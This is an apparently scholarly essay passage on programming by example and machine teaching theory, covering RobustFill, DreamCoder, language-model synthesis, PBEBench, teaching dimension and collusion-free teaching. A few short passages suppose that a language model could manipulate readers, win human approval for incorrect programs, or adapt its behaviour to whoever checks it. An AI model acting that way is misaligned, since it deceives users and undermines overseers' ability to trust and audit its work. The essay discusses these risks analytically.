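They had only a few hundred real spreadsheet tasks, too few for training, so a computer generated 256 million random programs in the language and ran them on random strings of characters. The strings only had to suit the program. For example, a program that looked for a fourth number needed a string with at least four numbers. The network learned to recover each program from its inputs and outputs.

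This training method determines the prior. Suppose that training draws program p with probability P(p), and that the choice of inputs doesn't depend on the program. A perfectly trained network would then give every program consistent with the examples the probability

P(p) / Σ P(p′),

where the sum covers the version space, and it would give all other programs a probability of zero. The mix of training programs therefore acts as the prior, even though nobody writes down a ranking.

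Real networks only approximate this. The network's best guess fitted the examples only about half the time, so Devlin and colleagues had it generate up to 1,000 candidate programs, ran them all, and kept the highest-scoring one that fitted. They tested it on 205 real spreadsheet tasks with four examples each, and counted a task as solved only if the program was right on six further rows. The network solved 92%, the same as Excel's Flash Fill, whose developers had used those same tasks to build it. When the examples contained typing errors, the network solved 80% and Flash Fill solved 6%.

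Devlin and colleagues also trained a network to write the missing outputs without writing a program. It solved 53% of the tasks, compared with 81% for a similar network that wrote programs. A program can be run on the examples and rejected if it fails, but there is no such check for an output the network writes for a new row.

RobustFill's network was trained without any real names or addresses, yet it did well on real spreadsheets. That is good evidence that a network doesn't need to be trained on human text to use a language like FlashFill's, although people still designed the language itself.

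### A system that extends its own language

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a system that adds to its language as it solves problems. It repeats a cycle of three phases:

1. **Wake.** DreamCoder searches for programs that solve a set of training tasks, with a network guiding the search.
2. **Abstraction.** It looks for fragments that its solutions have in common, and adds useful ones to its library as new operations.
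3. **Dreaming.** It generates random programs from the enlarged library, and uses these and its earlier solutions to train the network.

In the abstraction phase, DreamCoder tries to minimise the length of the library plus the total length of its solutions rewritten with that library. Suppose a fragment takes 30 bits and appears in ten solutions, for a total of 300 bits. If it becomes a library operation that takes 6 bits to call, the total falls to 30 + 60 = 90 bits. Adding a fragment that appears only once would increase the total, so DreamCoder leaves it out.

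DreamCoder builds its library in layers. When it worked on lists, it first learned to filter them, then to find the largest number, then the nth largest, and finally to sort. Its sorting program makes five calls to the library and took less than ten minutes to find. The same program written in the original operations makes 32 calls, and a brute-force search for it would take more than 10⁷² years.

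On 108 text-editing problems from a synthesis competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards. It started with general operations on lists and trained on 128 automatically generated tasks. In another experiment, it received numerical data for 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. After eight cycles, it had found 93% of them and built its own vector algebra.

DreamCoder comes close to automating Goodman's idea of entrenchment, because operations that have often been useful tend to become short and therefore probable. It also has the same weakness. If many training tasks capitalised three rows and then switched to lower case, the library would probably acquire something like UPWER. DreamCoder removes the need to design the final language by hand, but people still have to choose the tasks. Ellis and colleagues took the physical laws from exam revision sheets,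 so people had already chosen which regularities were worth learning.

### Language models that write Python

In *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, Li and Ellis (2024) tested whether language models could make special-purpose languages unnecessary. A language model learns to predict text from a huge collection of human writing, including a lot of program code. Li and Ellis gave a model the examples and had it write many Python programs. They ran each program and returned one at random from those that fit the examples.

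Models with only this general training did poorly in 2024, so Li and Ellis fine-tuned one, training it further on a narrower set of data. They used tasks about lists of numbers, text editing, and line drawings, where the program had to move a pen to reproduce a picture. They started with 40 to 200 problems for each kind of task. A language model wrote new programs and inputs in the same style, and Python computed the outputs.

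On a difficult set of text-editing tasks, the fine-tuned model returned a program that was right on every hidden row 82% of the time, compared with 33% for Flash Fill. It generated a correct program for 88% of the tasks, but for 6% of the tasks it returned a wrong one that also fit the examples. FlashFill++, a newer synthesizer with a hand-designed language, could generate a correct program for nearly all the tasks, but its developers didn't report how often it would return that program.

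The language model could also solve tasks that depend on what the text means. Given "NY" → "New York" and "CA" → "California", it wrote a program containing a table of American states. It could likewise write the table of months that FlashFill lacked.

Performance fell when the test tasks differed from the fine-tuning tasks. A smaller version of the model solved 76% of the difficult text tasks after fine-tuning on similar ones, but 59% after fine-tuning on an easier set. Li and Ellis recovered some of the loss by letting the model attempt the new tasks, adding the programs that worked to its starting problems, and fine-tuning again. This method raised accuracy by around ten percentage points or more in every domain and roughly tripled the number of long drawing programs the model could find. The method didn't help with drawings very unlike the ones the model could already solve.

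Singhal and colleagues use a language model without fine-tuning. They prompt it with some of 200 labelled examples to write programs. They then run the programs on the remaining examples and keep the one with the fewest errors. This method often found the exact rule, including for tasks where their trained networks failed. When the rule was whether a number is prime, the model's first programs checked for simple patterns in the digits, and later ones checked remainders after division. The final program used the Miller–Rabin test, a standard method for recognising primes, and matched every label.

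The held-out examples make a strong guarantee possible. Suppose that a model proposes 50 programs without seeing these examples. By the same reasoning as in the PAC bound, the number needed to be 95% sure that no program with an error above 5% passes them all is

(ln 50 + ln 20) / 0.05 ≈ 138.

The bound now counts only the candidates that the model proposed, so it does not depend on the programs' length or on how the model came up with them. The model's knowledge affects whether any of the 50 candidates is correct. For primes, that knowledge came from human writing, although it is about numbers rather than people.

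### Sound changes in meaningless strings

Giving a language model tasks that have no meaning is one way to test how much it depends on meaning. *PBEBench* (Naik, Prakam and colleagues, 2025) takes its idea from historical linguistics, which explains how words change through a series of sound laws. The order of the laws matters. In Tusom, the word for "snail" comes from an older form, "lin", which lost its final n before a change to final i's altered its vowel. If the vowel change had come first, it would not have affected this word, because the i was not yet at the end.

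A PBEBench task contains random strings of letters and the results of applying several replacement rules in order. For example, a rule that replaces "c" with "wa" turns "wcw" into "wwaw", and a later rule might then change the new letters. The solver has to find a sequence of rules that produces all the outputs. On tasks with five examples and two to five rules, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 72.4%. Qwen3-32B solved 1.8% when it answered immediately and 41.9% when it could reason first. Its training on human text was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from more search and checking.

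With much longer sequences of rules, even GPT-5 solved fewer than 5% of the hard tasks. The models are from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do. PBEBench also tests only whether a model can find a program that fits the examples, because it scores the rules on the same strings the model has seen. A user would need the program to work on new strings too.

Artificial data can be useful for real languages too. *Programming by Example meets Historical Linguistics* (2025) compares four ways to generate training data for sound laws. Its best model had a third as many parameters as the next best language model and a 6% higher pass rate. According to Naik and colleagues, language models benefit more from training on logically consistent artificial sound laws than on real ones.

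### Examples that fit two rules

PBEBench removes meaning from the strings but doesn't measure how a model chooses between rules that both fit. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) studied that choice in GPT-3 in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. They gave it 16 labelled texts and asked it to label a new one, not to write a program. In one experiment, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review, and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review. A label of 1 could therefore mean "positive" or "about a film". The two rules gave different labels for the new texts, such as positive restaurant reviews, and GPT-3 strongly favoured sentiment.

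Si and colleagues compared the original GPT-3 with a version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Some tasks used pairs of sentences whose labels could depend either on whether the first sentence implied the second or on a shallower feature, such as whether they shared the same words. The original model tended to use the shallower feature, while the instruction-trained one used implication. They suggest that the extra training may have included similar tasks. In any case, training the model to follow instructions seems to have moved its bias towards the rules people usually intend.

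They then tried to make the instruction-trained model label sentence pairs by a less usual feature, such as whether the text came from a government document or from fiction, or whether the second sentence was longer than the first. The table gives the percentage of new texts that the model labelled by the intended feature.

| What the model received | Government or fiction | Longer or shorter |
|---|---|---|
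| Ambiguous examples labelled 0 and 1 | 28.7% | 27.3% |
| The same, with labels that hint at the feature | 95.5% | 22.8% |
| The same, with a written instruction | 70.7% | 34.1% |
| The same, with an explanation after each example | 76.4% | 53.8% |
| Eight of the 16 examples fit only the intended feature | 66.0% | 40.1% |

For the type of document, two meaningful label words were more effective than eight examples that settled the question. This is a problem for the argument's first premise, that an example fixes only that this input must give this output. If the output is an English word, a language model can treat it as a hint about the task, so the user is partly instructing it in words. The effect depends on the feature, since the words "long" and "short" didn't help.

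The last row also shows the disadvantage of not having a program to run. A synthesizer that tested candidate programs against the examples would reject the wrong rule after one conflicting example. GPT-3 was given eight conflicting examples and still followed the wrong rule about a third of the time for the type of document and more than half the time for length.

GPT-3 is an old model, and these biases may not carry over to newer ones. Si and colleagues cite two 2023 studies that found larger models are better at learning from labels that are reversed or unrelated to the task.

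The experiments also don't establish that GPT-3 represented what its users wanted. It may have favoured features that often matter in human text, in which case its bias would be a prior shaped by human writing rather than a general model of people. A more direct test of its reliance on meaning would run the same task twice, once with real state names and once with every name replaced by random letters. But accuracy could drop because GPT-3 could no longer use its knowledge of geography, rather than any knowledge of people.

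### A prior learned from human text

Language models weaken the case for premise 2, which requires a program space not derived from people. Python is much less specialised than FlashFill's language, and nobody designed it around names and dates. But the space of Python programs is far too large to search without guidance, and the language model that guides the search learned from human writing. When such a system succeeds with a few examples, it also relies on a large amount of information from people.

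Language models also cast doubt on the weaker conclusion that FlashFill supported, which depended on FlashFill having no general model of humans. A language model learns a lot about what people believe and approve of, and fine-tuning it on spreadsheet tasks doesn't necessarily remove that knowledge.

Suppose a user supplies two customer complaints, each with the reply she sent, and gives no instructions in words. FlashFill could at most copy and rearrange pieces of the text. A language model could infer that the replies are meant to calm the customer down and write new ones that do. Unlike FlashFill, it could therefore manipulate the person who reads the result.

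The adaptation method that Li and Ellis tested could create the same audit problem as a ranking trained on users' feedback. In the experiments, the system kept programs that reproduced the given outputs, but they intend the method to resemble real use, in which people say whether a program behaved correctly. A model that already encodes information about what people tend to overlook might learn to win their approval for incorrect programs more easily than a ranking could.

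A language model might still need only the list of states, and not a general model of humans, to write a program that expands "NY". But Kumar and Garrabrant are concerned with what a system could do with its knowledge, and it is hard to verify that a large network did not use part of that knowledge.

### Keeping the language model out of the finished system

Researchers can still avoid human text by training a network on random programs, as Balog and Devlin did, and they continue to improve this method. In *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example*, Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026) trained two networks from scratch. One proposes an intermediate result, and the other writes a short piece of code to reach it.

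In one of their tasks, the program turns [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4] by subtracting 2, keeping the positive numbers and doubling them. The correct first intermediate result is [7, −1, 2, −2, −1]. The proposal [7, 0, 2, 3, −1] matches it in three of five places, so a network that learns by imitation gets only a small penalty for it. But no operation that treats each number separately can produce this proposal, because the two 1s in the input become 0 and −1.

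Zenkner and colleagues therefore also rewarded the first network according to how likely its proposal was to lead the second to write the correct next step. The resulting proposals matched the reference solutions less often but led to more correct programs. The system solved some tasks that the second network failed even when given the reference steps, and fewer than 2% of those solutions were the same as the reference program. A synthesizer can evidently do better by finding its own steps than by copying those in its training data. Without any imitation, however, the first network's proposals became meaningless and the system solved fewer than 20% of tasks.

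Another option is to use a language model once, to build a synthesizer that works without it. In *ReaComp*, Naik, Mathur and colleagues (2026) collected about 100 records of a language model's reasoning on PBEBench tasks, including successes and failures. They gave the records to AI coding agents, which wrote ordinary programs that search for replacement rules. The agents could test their work but never saw the correct rules.

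On the harder PBEBench tasks, which have up to 20 rules, seven of these solvers together found a consistent program for 84.7%. The solvers were derived from the reasoning of a language model that solved 68.4% with 32 attempts per task. Building the seven solvers cost $7.11, while running the language model on the test cost $57.83. When the language model attempted only the tasks that the solvers had failed, the combined score rose to 85.8%.

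A solver of this kind is a file of code, so people can read it and run it without a language model. It is very unlikely to contain a general human model, even though the system that wrote it may have one. The method has so far worked on tasks with clear formal rules. A solver for spreadsheets would still need tables of months and states, but a language model could write those once and a person could check them.

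The same separation is possible for a single task. The program that expands "NY" contains a list of states and a line that looks them up. The user can run this program without the language model, and it cannot adapt its behaviour to whoever is checking it unless its code includes instructions to do so. This is an advantage over having a language model fill in each row, since each output could then depend on anything the model has learned.

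The user gets this protection only if someone reads the code, as Gulwani did with the slash-counting program, or limits what it can do. Python programs can delete files or send data over the internet, which FlashFill's programs could not. A synthesizer that writes Python should therefore run its programs in a restricted environment with access only to the user's column. This would restore the limits that made FlashFill's language safe.

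## Teaching dimension, and when chosen examples become a code

The third premise of the argument from examples is that the learner need not use the fact that a person chose the examples. The user can still choose helpful examples, as long as the learner ignores any information in the choice itself. Researchers in machine teaching, the theory of learning from examples that a helpful teacher selects, have worked out how much information the choice could carry and how many examples a learner could save by using it.

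They mostly study tasks with yes/no answers. A concept is a set of inputs, such as the rows that a program should flag, and a concept class is the set of all concepts that the learner considers possible. A teaching set for a concept is a set of correctly labelled examples that fits this concept and no other in the class. The teaching dimension of a class 𝒞 is the size of the smallest teaching set for whichever concept is hardest to teach:

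TD(𝒞) = max over C in 𝒞 of min { |S| : C is the only concept in 𝒞 consistent with S }.

*Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles, 2019) credits this definition to Shinohara and Miyano (1991) and Goldman and Kearns (1995). The learner in this model reads the examples literally. It rules out the concepts that don't fit them and returns the one that is left, so it satisfies the third premise by construction.

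Suppose a user has a column of 100 invoices and at most one is fraudulent. The class then contains 101 concepts, one for each invoice and one for "none of them". If invoice 37 is fraudulent, one example is enough, because no other concept labels invoice 37 "yes". If none is fraudulent, the user has to label all 100 invoices "no", because after 99 the last could still be fraudulent. The teaching dimension is therefore 100, and for m invoices it is m, even though all but one of the concepts need only one example.

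The number falls to 1 if the learner prefers "none of them" whenever that fits the examples. The user can then teach this concept with no examples, and any other concept with one. A shared expectation that fraud is rare has replaced 100 examples. This expectation is a prior that contains some information about invoices but doesn't represent any person. But a user who has checked every invoice and found no fraud gives no examples, and neither does a user who hasn't started checking, so the learner returns the same answer to both.

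Gao, Ries and colleagues (2017), in *Preference-based Teaching*, turned this idea into a general method. The teacher and learner agree on an order of preference over the concepts, and the learner returns the most preferred concept that fits the examples. The teacher then has to rule out only the concepts that the order does not rank below the target. This can reduce the number of examples needed from infinitely many to one. Suppose the concepts are "every number from 0 up to a", where a can be any number from 0 up to but not including 1. Without an agreed order, no finite set of examples is a teaching set, because some slightly higher limit will always fit too. If the learner prefers lower limits, the single example "a: yes" is enough. However, the teacher has to choose exactly that number, because a random number below the limit would lead the learner to set the limit too low.

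### How much information a choice of inputs can hold

The labels are not the only part of an example set that can hold information. If there are 100 possible inputs and the teacher shows three of them, she can choose the three in

(100 × 99 × 98) / 6 = 161,700

ways. One choice out of 161,700 can hold about 17 bits, whereas three yes/no labels can hold only 3. If the learner also pays attention to the order of the examples, there are 970,200 possibilities, or nearly 20 bits.

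A teacher and learner could exploit this by agreeing on a code. They would number both the concepts and the sets of three inputs from 1 to 161,700. To teach a concept, the teacher would show the set with the same number, and the learner would look up that number and ignore the labels. The learner would always return the right concept, and anyone who checked the examples would find every label correct. Yet the examples would contain very little evidence about the concept. Three labels can divide 161,700 concepts into at most eight groups, so for any three inputs, at least one combination of labels fits more than 20,000 concepts.

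This is collusion, an agreed code in which examples identify a concept regardless of what they show about it. Hernández-Orallo and Telle (2018), in *Finite Biased Teaching with Infinite Concept Classes*, describe a simpler version with one example, in which the first input stands for the first concept, the second for the second, and so on. No Excel user chooses examples this way. The calculation gives an upper limit on how much a choice of rows could convey to a learner, and ordinary choices presumably convey far less.

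### Goldman and Mathias's test

Theorists want to allow helpful teaching but not codes, so they need a way to tell them apart. Goldman and Mathias proposed the most widely used test in 1996. Let T(C) be the examples that the teacher gives for concept C, and L(S) the concept that the learner returns for a set of examples S. A teacher and learner who succeed on every concept pass the test if

L(S) = L(T(C)) = C

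for every concept C and every S that contains T(C) and is consistent with C. In other words, further correct examples must not change the learner's answer.

The lookup table usually fails this test. Suppose input 37 stands for concept 37 and input 52 for concept 52, and both concepts give the same labels to these two inputs. When the teacher shows input 37, the learner returns concept 37, and it must still do so if someone adds input 52, correctly labelled. But the same two labelled examples could also arise from teaching concept 52 with input 52 and then adding input 37, in which case the learner must return concept 52. It can't return both concepts for the same examples, so it fails.

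A learner with a preference order always passes this test. It chooses the concept it prefers among all those that fit the examples, and further examples consistent with that concept can only remove other candidates. Those examples can still make the learner more confident. In one case from Hernández-Orallo and Telle, a concept starts with a probability of 5%. Two examples make it the most probable concept that fits, at about 56%, and a third raises its probability to 71% without changing the answer.

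Passing the test doesn't rule out the use of a code. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that "coding trick" has no generally accepted definition. One reason they give is that all teaching of this kind resembles coding, since the teacher sends a set of examples and the learner decodes it into a concept.

Human conventions illustrate the difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and Telle point out that most people who are told that dollars, euros and yen are examples of a concept and Deutschmarks are not will understand that the concept is currencies that are legal tender today. Four examples are enough only because the listener knows that Germany gave up the mark and has a sense of which concepts people bother to teach. A learner could hold the same knowledge as a ranking of concepts, with "current legal tender" far above "currencies with short names". Its answer would stay the same if the teacher added pounds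 as another example, so it passes the test.

The test therefore allows shared human conventions that take the form of an order, but it also allows strange ones. Suppose a learner's order starts with the program that capitalises three rows and then switches to lower case. A user who wants that program can teach it without any examples, and no example consistent with it will change the learner's answer. The test depends only on whether the answer is stable, and an order gives stable answers whether it comes from help forums, a language model or a private agreement.

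No order makes every concept easy to teach. If the user may want to flag any combination of 100 rows, there are 2¹⁰⁰ concepts, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues report that under every order, at least one concept takes 100 examples. Moving some concepts up the order moves others down. An order that makes teaching easy in practice must therefore match what people tend to teach, so it relies on the kind of human information that the argument's second premise is meant to do without.

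### No-clash teaching

A teaching method can pass Goldman and Mathias's test without using an order. Kirkpatrick and colleagues looked for the passing method that needs the fewest examples. In their terms, two concepts clash if each fits the examples the teacher would give for the other. In no-clash teaching, the teacher assigns each concept a set of examples so that no two concepts clash. The no-clash teaching dimension is the number of examples the hardest concept needs under the best such assignment.

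Their theorem states that a teacher's assignment has a learner that passes the test if and only if no two concepts clash. The proof has two parts:

1. Suppose a teacher and learner pass, but concepts C and C′ clash. Put their example sets together. The combined set fits both concepts. Because it contains T(C), the learner must return C, and because it contains T(C′), the learner must return C′. It cannot return both, so there was no clash.
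2. Suppose no two concepts clash. Let the learner search for a concept that fits all the examples it has received and whose own example set is among them. There can't be two such concepts, because each would then fit the other's example set and they would clash. The learner therefore finds the right concept, and further correct examples do not change its answer.

Every method that passes is therefore a form of no-clash teaching, so none can use fewer examples in the worst case than the no-clash dimension.

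Their example has four inputs and four concepts. We can think of the inputs as seasons and each concept as the two neighbouring seasons in which a shop sells a product: spring–summer, summer–autumn, autumn–winter or winter–spring. A literal learner needs two examples, because any single label fits two of the concepts. In no-clash teaching, one example is enough if the teacher always names the first season of the pair. The example "spring: yes" then stands for spring–summer. It also fits winter–spring, but the teacher would have taught that with "winter: yes", which does not fit spring–summer.

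This learner cannot be using a preference order. Given "spring", it must choose spring–summer over winter–spring; given "winter", winter–spring over autumn–winter; given "autumn", autumn–winter over summer–autumn; and given "summer", summer–autumn over spring–summer. These preferences form a cycle, so no ranking contains them all. *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (Mansouri, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes preference-based teaching as corresponding to one fixed order, while in no-clash teaching the learner's preferences can change with the version space.

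Instead, the learner needs to know that the teacher names the first season. This knowledge is a model of the teacher, though a very small one, so no-clash teaching can violate the third premise in a way that preference-based teaching does not.

A second case from Kirkpatrick and colleagues shows how much information the choice of input can carry and still pass the test. The user wants to flag some combination of two rows, A and B. The learner needs two bits to identify one of the four combinations, but this assignment teaches each combination with one yes/no label.

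| Rows to flag | The teacher's only example |
|---|---|
| Neither | A: no |
| A only | B: no |
| B only | B: yes |
| Both | A: yes |

No two concepts clash. For instance, "B: yes" also fits "both", but "A: yes" does not fit "B only". The label and the choice of row each provide one bit. By applying the same scheme to each pair in a longer list, the teacher can teach any combination of 100 rows with 50 labels, whereas a literal learner needs 100.

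To most people this would look like a code, since nothing about "A: yes" suggests that B is also included. Fallat, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *On Batch Teaching Without Collusion*, doubted the test for a related reason. In the four-concept example, a teacher who always names the last season would do just as well as one who always names the first, and both use the same four examples. The learner has to find out which convention the teacher is using before it can interpret "spring", and exchanging that information could itself count as collusion.

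They therefore propose a stronger test, which requires that a finite class have no other valid way to assign the same example sets to its concepts. The learner can then work out what each set stands for from the collection of sets alone. The seasons fail this test, and so does the table above, because swapping A and B throughout gives a different assignment with the same four examples. The invoices pass because "Invoice 37: yes" can stand for only one concept, and so can each of the other 99, which leaves the empty set of examples for "none of them". Fallat and colleagues prove that preference-based teaching needs the fewest examples of any method that passes the stronger test on every finite part of a class.

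These results are fairly favorable to the third premise. Ignoring the teacher's choice gives up the difference between preference-based and no-clash teaching, which is a factor of two when the user can flag any even-sized set of rows. A good order saved much more, reducing the examples needed from 100 to 1 for the invoices and from infinitely many to 1 for the limits. In these cases, the prior matters far more than any inference from the teacher's choice, so the argument depends more on the second premise.

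However, the comparison assumes a teacher who knows the whole class and finds the best possible examples. Kirkpatrick and colleagues prove that even deciding whether one example per concept is enough for no-clash teaching is NP-hard, so there is no known fast method for large classes. For preference-based teaching of finite classes, a computer can answer the same question in linear time, so the work grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. People are unlikely to follow an optimal no-clash scheme unless someone gives it to them, and the examples they actually choose could be more or less informative than the theory's.

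Spreadsheet users also tend to give examples one at a time, after seeing the synthesizer's latest suggestion. Mansouri and colleagues say that collusion is not well understood in this setting. They extend the test by requiring a learner that has a single most preferred concept to keep that concept as long as later examples fit it.

### The link to random examples

Theorists want to know how the number of chosen examples needed to identify a concept relates to the number of random ones. The number of random examples depends mainly on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if its concepts produce every combination of yes/no labels on those inputs, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. The VC dimension is 1 for the invoices, because any one invoice could be fraudulent or not, but no two can both be fraudulent. It is 2 for the seasons,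 because the four concepts give all four combinations of labels to spring and summer.

The ordinary teaching dimension has no fixed relation to the VC dimension. The invoices have a teaching dimension of 100 and a VC dimension of 1, while other classes have a teaching dimension of 1 and a VC dimension as large as we like. The no-clash dimension, however, is perhaps never larger than the VC dimension. It is smaller for the seasons and equal for the invoices, and Fallat and colleagues knew of no class where it is larger. If there is no such class, a teacher who passes Goldman and Mathias's test will never need more examples than the VC dimension.

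Theorists have proved only a much weaker bound. A 2017 result by Hu and colleagues implies that a class with VC dimension d has a no-clash dimension of at most about 39.4d² − 3.6d, which allows up to 150 examples when d is 2.

*The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (Liu and Li, 2026) presents a proof of the simple rule for all finite classes. The proof removes every concept that some set of d labelled inputs singles out, then repeats this with the remaining concepts until none are left. The examples that singled out a concept become its teaching set. Two concepts can't clash, because the examples for whichever one is removed first don't fit any concept that remains. This part of the argument is correct, but it depends on a lemma that at least one concept can be removed at every stage.

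The lemma is false. In *Recursive Teaching Dimension, VC-Dimension and Sample Compression*, Doliwa, Fan and colleagues (2014) describe a class that Manfred Warmuth found. It has five inputs and these ten concepts, where 1 means yes and 0 means no:

11000, 01100, 00110, 00011, 10001, 01011, 01101, 10110, 10101, 11010

Its VC dimension is 2, yet no two labels single out a concept. "Yes" for the first two inputs fits both 11000 and 11010, and every other combination of labels on any two inputs also fits two or three concepts. Liu and Li's procedure therefore cannot remove any concept.

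The proof also fails for a more general reason. An older method, recursive teaching, is based on removing the easiest concepts first and then repeating the process. Its dimension is the largest number of examples needed at any stage, and Gao and colleagues show that for finite classes this equals the preference-based dimension. If Liu and Li's argument were right, the recursive teaching dimension could never exceed the VC dimension either, but for Warmuth's class it is 3 and the VC dimension is 2. Doliwa and colleagues combine n copies of the class to get a VC dimension of 2n and a recursive teaching dimension of 3n, so the gap can be as large as we like.

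Warmuth's class refutes the proof but not the rule, because its no-clash dimension is 2. In *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, Khazaliya and Kuske (2026) described the general question as open. They proved the rule for classes based on networks that can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. Each concept consists of one point and all the points directly linked to it. Two examples are always enough to teach such a concept, whereas the best previous limit was five.

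### Measuring examples in bits

All these dimensions count examples regardless of their length, which can be misleading for programs. For example, a single output identifies one of Zeugmann and Zilles's self-describing functions, but that output contains the number of a whole program. Teaching size avoids this problem by measuring how much space the examples take up, for instance in bits. With 100 possible inputs, each example takes about 6.6 bits for the input and one bit for its label, so three examples take about 23 bits. That total includes the 17 bits that a code could hide in the choice of inputs, which a count of examples would miss.

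In *When Redundancy Matters*, Ferri, Garigliotti and colleagues (2024) study a version in which the learner returns the simplest program consistent with the examples, and the teacher sends the smallest set of examples that leads it to the right one. This is a form of preference-based teaching in which the learner prefers simpler programs. They tested it on P3, a small programming language that can express any computation. The example sets usually took less space to send than the programs they identified. A likely reason is that many programs do the same thing, and the teacher doesn't need to specify which one she has in mind. For example, "powers of 2" and "the number of subsets of a set with n members" describe the same numbers.

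Hernández-Orallo and Telle obtained a similar result for the number of examples. In languages that can express any computation, there is no limit on how many examples the hardest program might need, but the average is small if short programs come up as targets much more often than long ones. This condition matters because one can make any average small by concentrating nearly all the probability on a few easy programs. It also raises Goodman's problem again, since the tasks people care about have to be short in the learner's language. The best examples may also be impossible to find. When Hernández-Orallo and Telle included running time in their measure of simplicity, a computer could carry out the learner's part but still could not choose the teacher's examples.

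In both of these methods, the learner ignores the teacher's reasons for choosing the examples. Ferri and colleagues also tried a method they call Greedy, in which the learner expects the teacher to send the smallest set that is enough to teach the program. It therefore rules out any program that a smaller set would have taught. For programs that Greedy and the simpler method can both teach, Greedy never needs a larger set of examples and often needs a smaller one.

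But Greedy can fail Goldman and Mathias's test. Suppose one row, "Anna" → "ANNA", is the set that teaches the program that converts every row to capitals. If the user adds "Boris" → "BORIS", the learner infers that she would have stopped after one row if she only wanted capitals, so it looks for a different program. The second row changes the learner's answer even though it fits the first one. A user who added that row just to be safe would get a program she didn't want.

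## How people choose examples and what learners infer from the choice

Suppose someone wants to teach the even numbers with three examples and shows 2, 2 and 2. All three are correct, but a learner would probably conclude that the concept is "the number 2". The examples 2, 18 and 202 work much better. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, point out that someone who picked even numbers at random, with repeats allowed, would be equally likely to produce either set. A helpful teacher would be more likely to choose the second, and a learner who knows this can infer more from the examples than from their labels alone. Psychologists have tested whether people teach and learn in this way.

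### Where a learner thinks the examples came from

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, distinguish three assumptions that a learner can make about the source of the examples:

- In weak sampling, someone picks an input without regard to the concept and then labels it correctly. A speaker who is thinking of cats might point to a desk and say "no".
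- In strong sampling, someone picks at random from the things that belong to the concept, so a speaker who is thinking of cats points to any cat.
- In pedagogical sampling, a teacher who knows the concept picks examples that will help the learner identify it.

Under weak sampling, the literal reading is correct because the choice of input contains no information about the concept. Strong sampling gives the learner a reason to prefer small concepts. Each member of a concept with |h| members has a probability of 1/|h| of being the next example, so n examples have a probability of (1/|h|)ⁿ.

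Suppose the concept is a set of numbers from 1 to 1,000 and the examples are 10, 40 and 250. These fit both "even numbers", which has 500 members, and "multiples of ten", which has 100. Each example is five times more likely if the concept is "multiples of ten", so all three together are 125 times more likely. A learner who began by favouring "even numbers" by ten to one would end up favouring "multiples of ten" by 12.5 to one. Under weak sampling the odds would stay at ten to one, because every number had the same chance of being picked whatever the concept was.

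This preference for the smallest concept that fits, which gets stronger with every example, is called the size principle. It explains why the strict pattern for product codes eventually became more probable than the loose one, because each code was 64 times more likely under the strict pattern. It also explains the trouble with giving 2, 2 and 2 as examples. That sequence is certain if the concept is "the number 2" but has a one in 125 million chance if the concept is "even numbers".

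### A teacher and a learner who reason about each other

Strong sampling doesn't attribute any purpose to the person giving the examples. To represent a purpose, Shafto and colleagues use two equations, in which d is a set of examples, h is a concept and ∝ means "is proportional to":

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

The teacher favours examples that would make the learner believe in the right concept. The learner combines a prior, P(h), with the probability that such a teacher would have chosen these examples. The number α describes how helpful the teacher is. When α is 0, she picks at random among correct examples, and as it grows she comes closer to picking only the best ones. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout.

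Each equation depends on the other, so one way to solve them is to start with random choices and alternate between the two. Suppose a bowl contains an apple and a pear, and a teacher points to the apple and says "wug". The word could mean "apple" or "fruit", and the learner considers these equally likely beforehand.

1. A literal learner still considers them equally likely, because the example fits both.
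2. Under strong sampling, a teacher who meant "apple" would have to point to the apple, while one who meant "fruit" would do so half the time. The probability of "apple" is therefore 1/(1 + 1/2), or 2/3.
3. A teacher who means "fruit" can anticipate this. Pointing to the apple would leave the learner only 1/3 confident in "fruit", whereas pointing to the pear would settle the matter. With α = 1, she points to the apple a quarter of the time.
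4. A learner who expects this gives "apple" a probability of 1/(1 + 1/4), or 4/5.

Further rounds give probabilities of 6/7 and 8/9, approaching 1. Shafto and colleagues stress that the equations describe the result of such reasoning, and that people might reach it without going through the steps.

The equations often have more than one solution. In the earlier seasons example, naming the first season of each pair satisfies them, and so does naming the last. But a teacher and learner who start from random choices will never arrive at either convention, because "spring" fits spring–summer and winter–spring equally well in every round. Helpfulness alone therefore doesn't produce the no-clash codes.

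### Whether it matters who picked the examples

Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum tested these ideas in 2007. Lewis and Frank describe and repeat the experiment in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* (2016). Participants saw many objects of a few shapes, each in several colours and patterns. They learned that three objects of the same shape, colour and pattern were called "wugs". For some participants, a teacher who knew the word picked all three. Others saw one wug and then picked two more themselves, which the experimenter confirmed were wugs. Everyone whose data were analysed had seen the same kind of evidence, but only the teacher's choices were a sample from the concept.

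As the size principle predicts, participants with a teacher more often concluded that "wug" meant only objects of that colour and pattern. The effect was large, at 1.49 standard deviations for 14 adults and 1.21 for 24 children, but with so few participants, the true effect for adults could be anywhere from 0.01 to 2.97.

Lewis and Frank repeated the experiment five times, with 803 adults after exclusions. The effect went in the same direction every time but was statistically significant only twice. From all the data combined, they estimate it at 0.53 standard deviations, about a third of the original size. People evidently take into account who picked the examples, but many generalise the same way regardless.

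The size principle may also depend on whether people see the examples together. Lewis and Frank cite Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011), who found that people did not narrow a word's meaning after several similar examples if the examples appeared one after another. Spreadsheet users usually type their examples one at a time, though a synthesizer retains the earlier ones.

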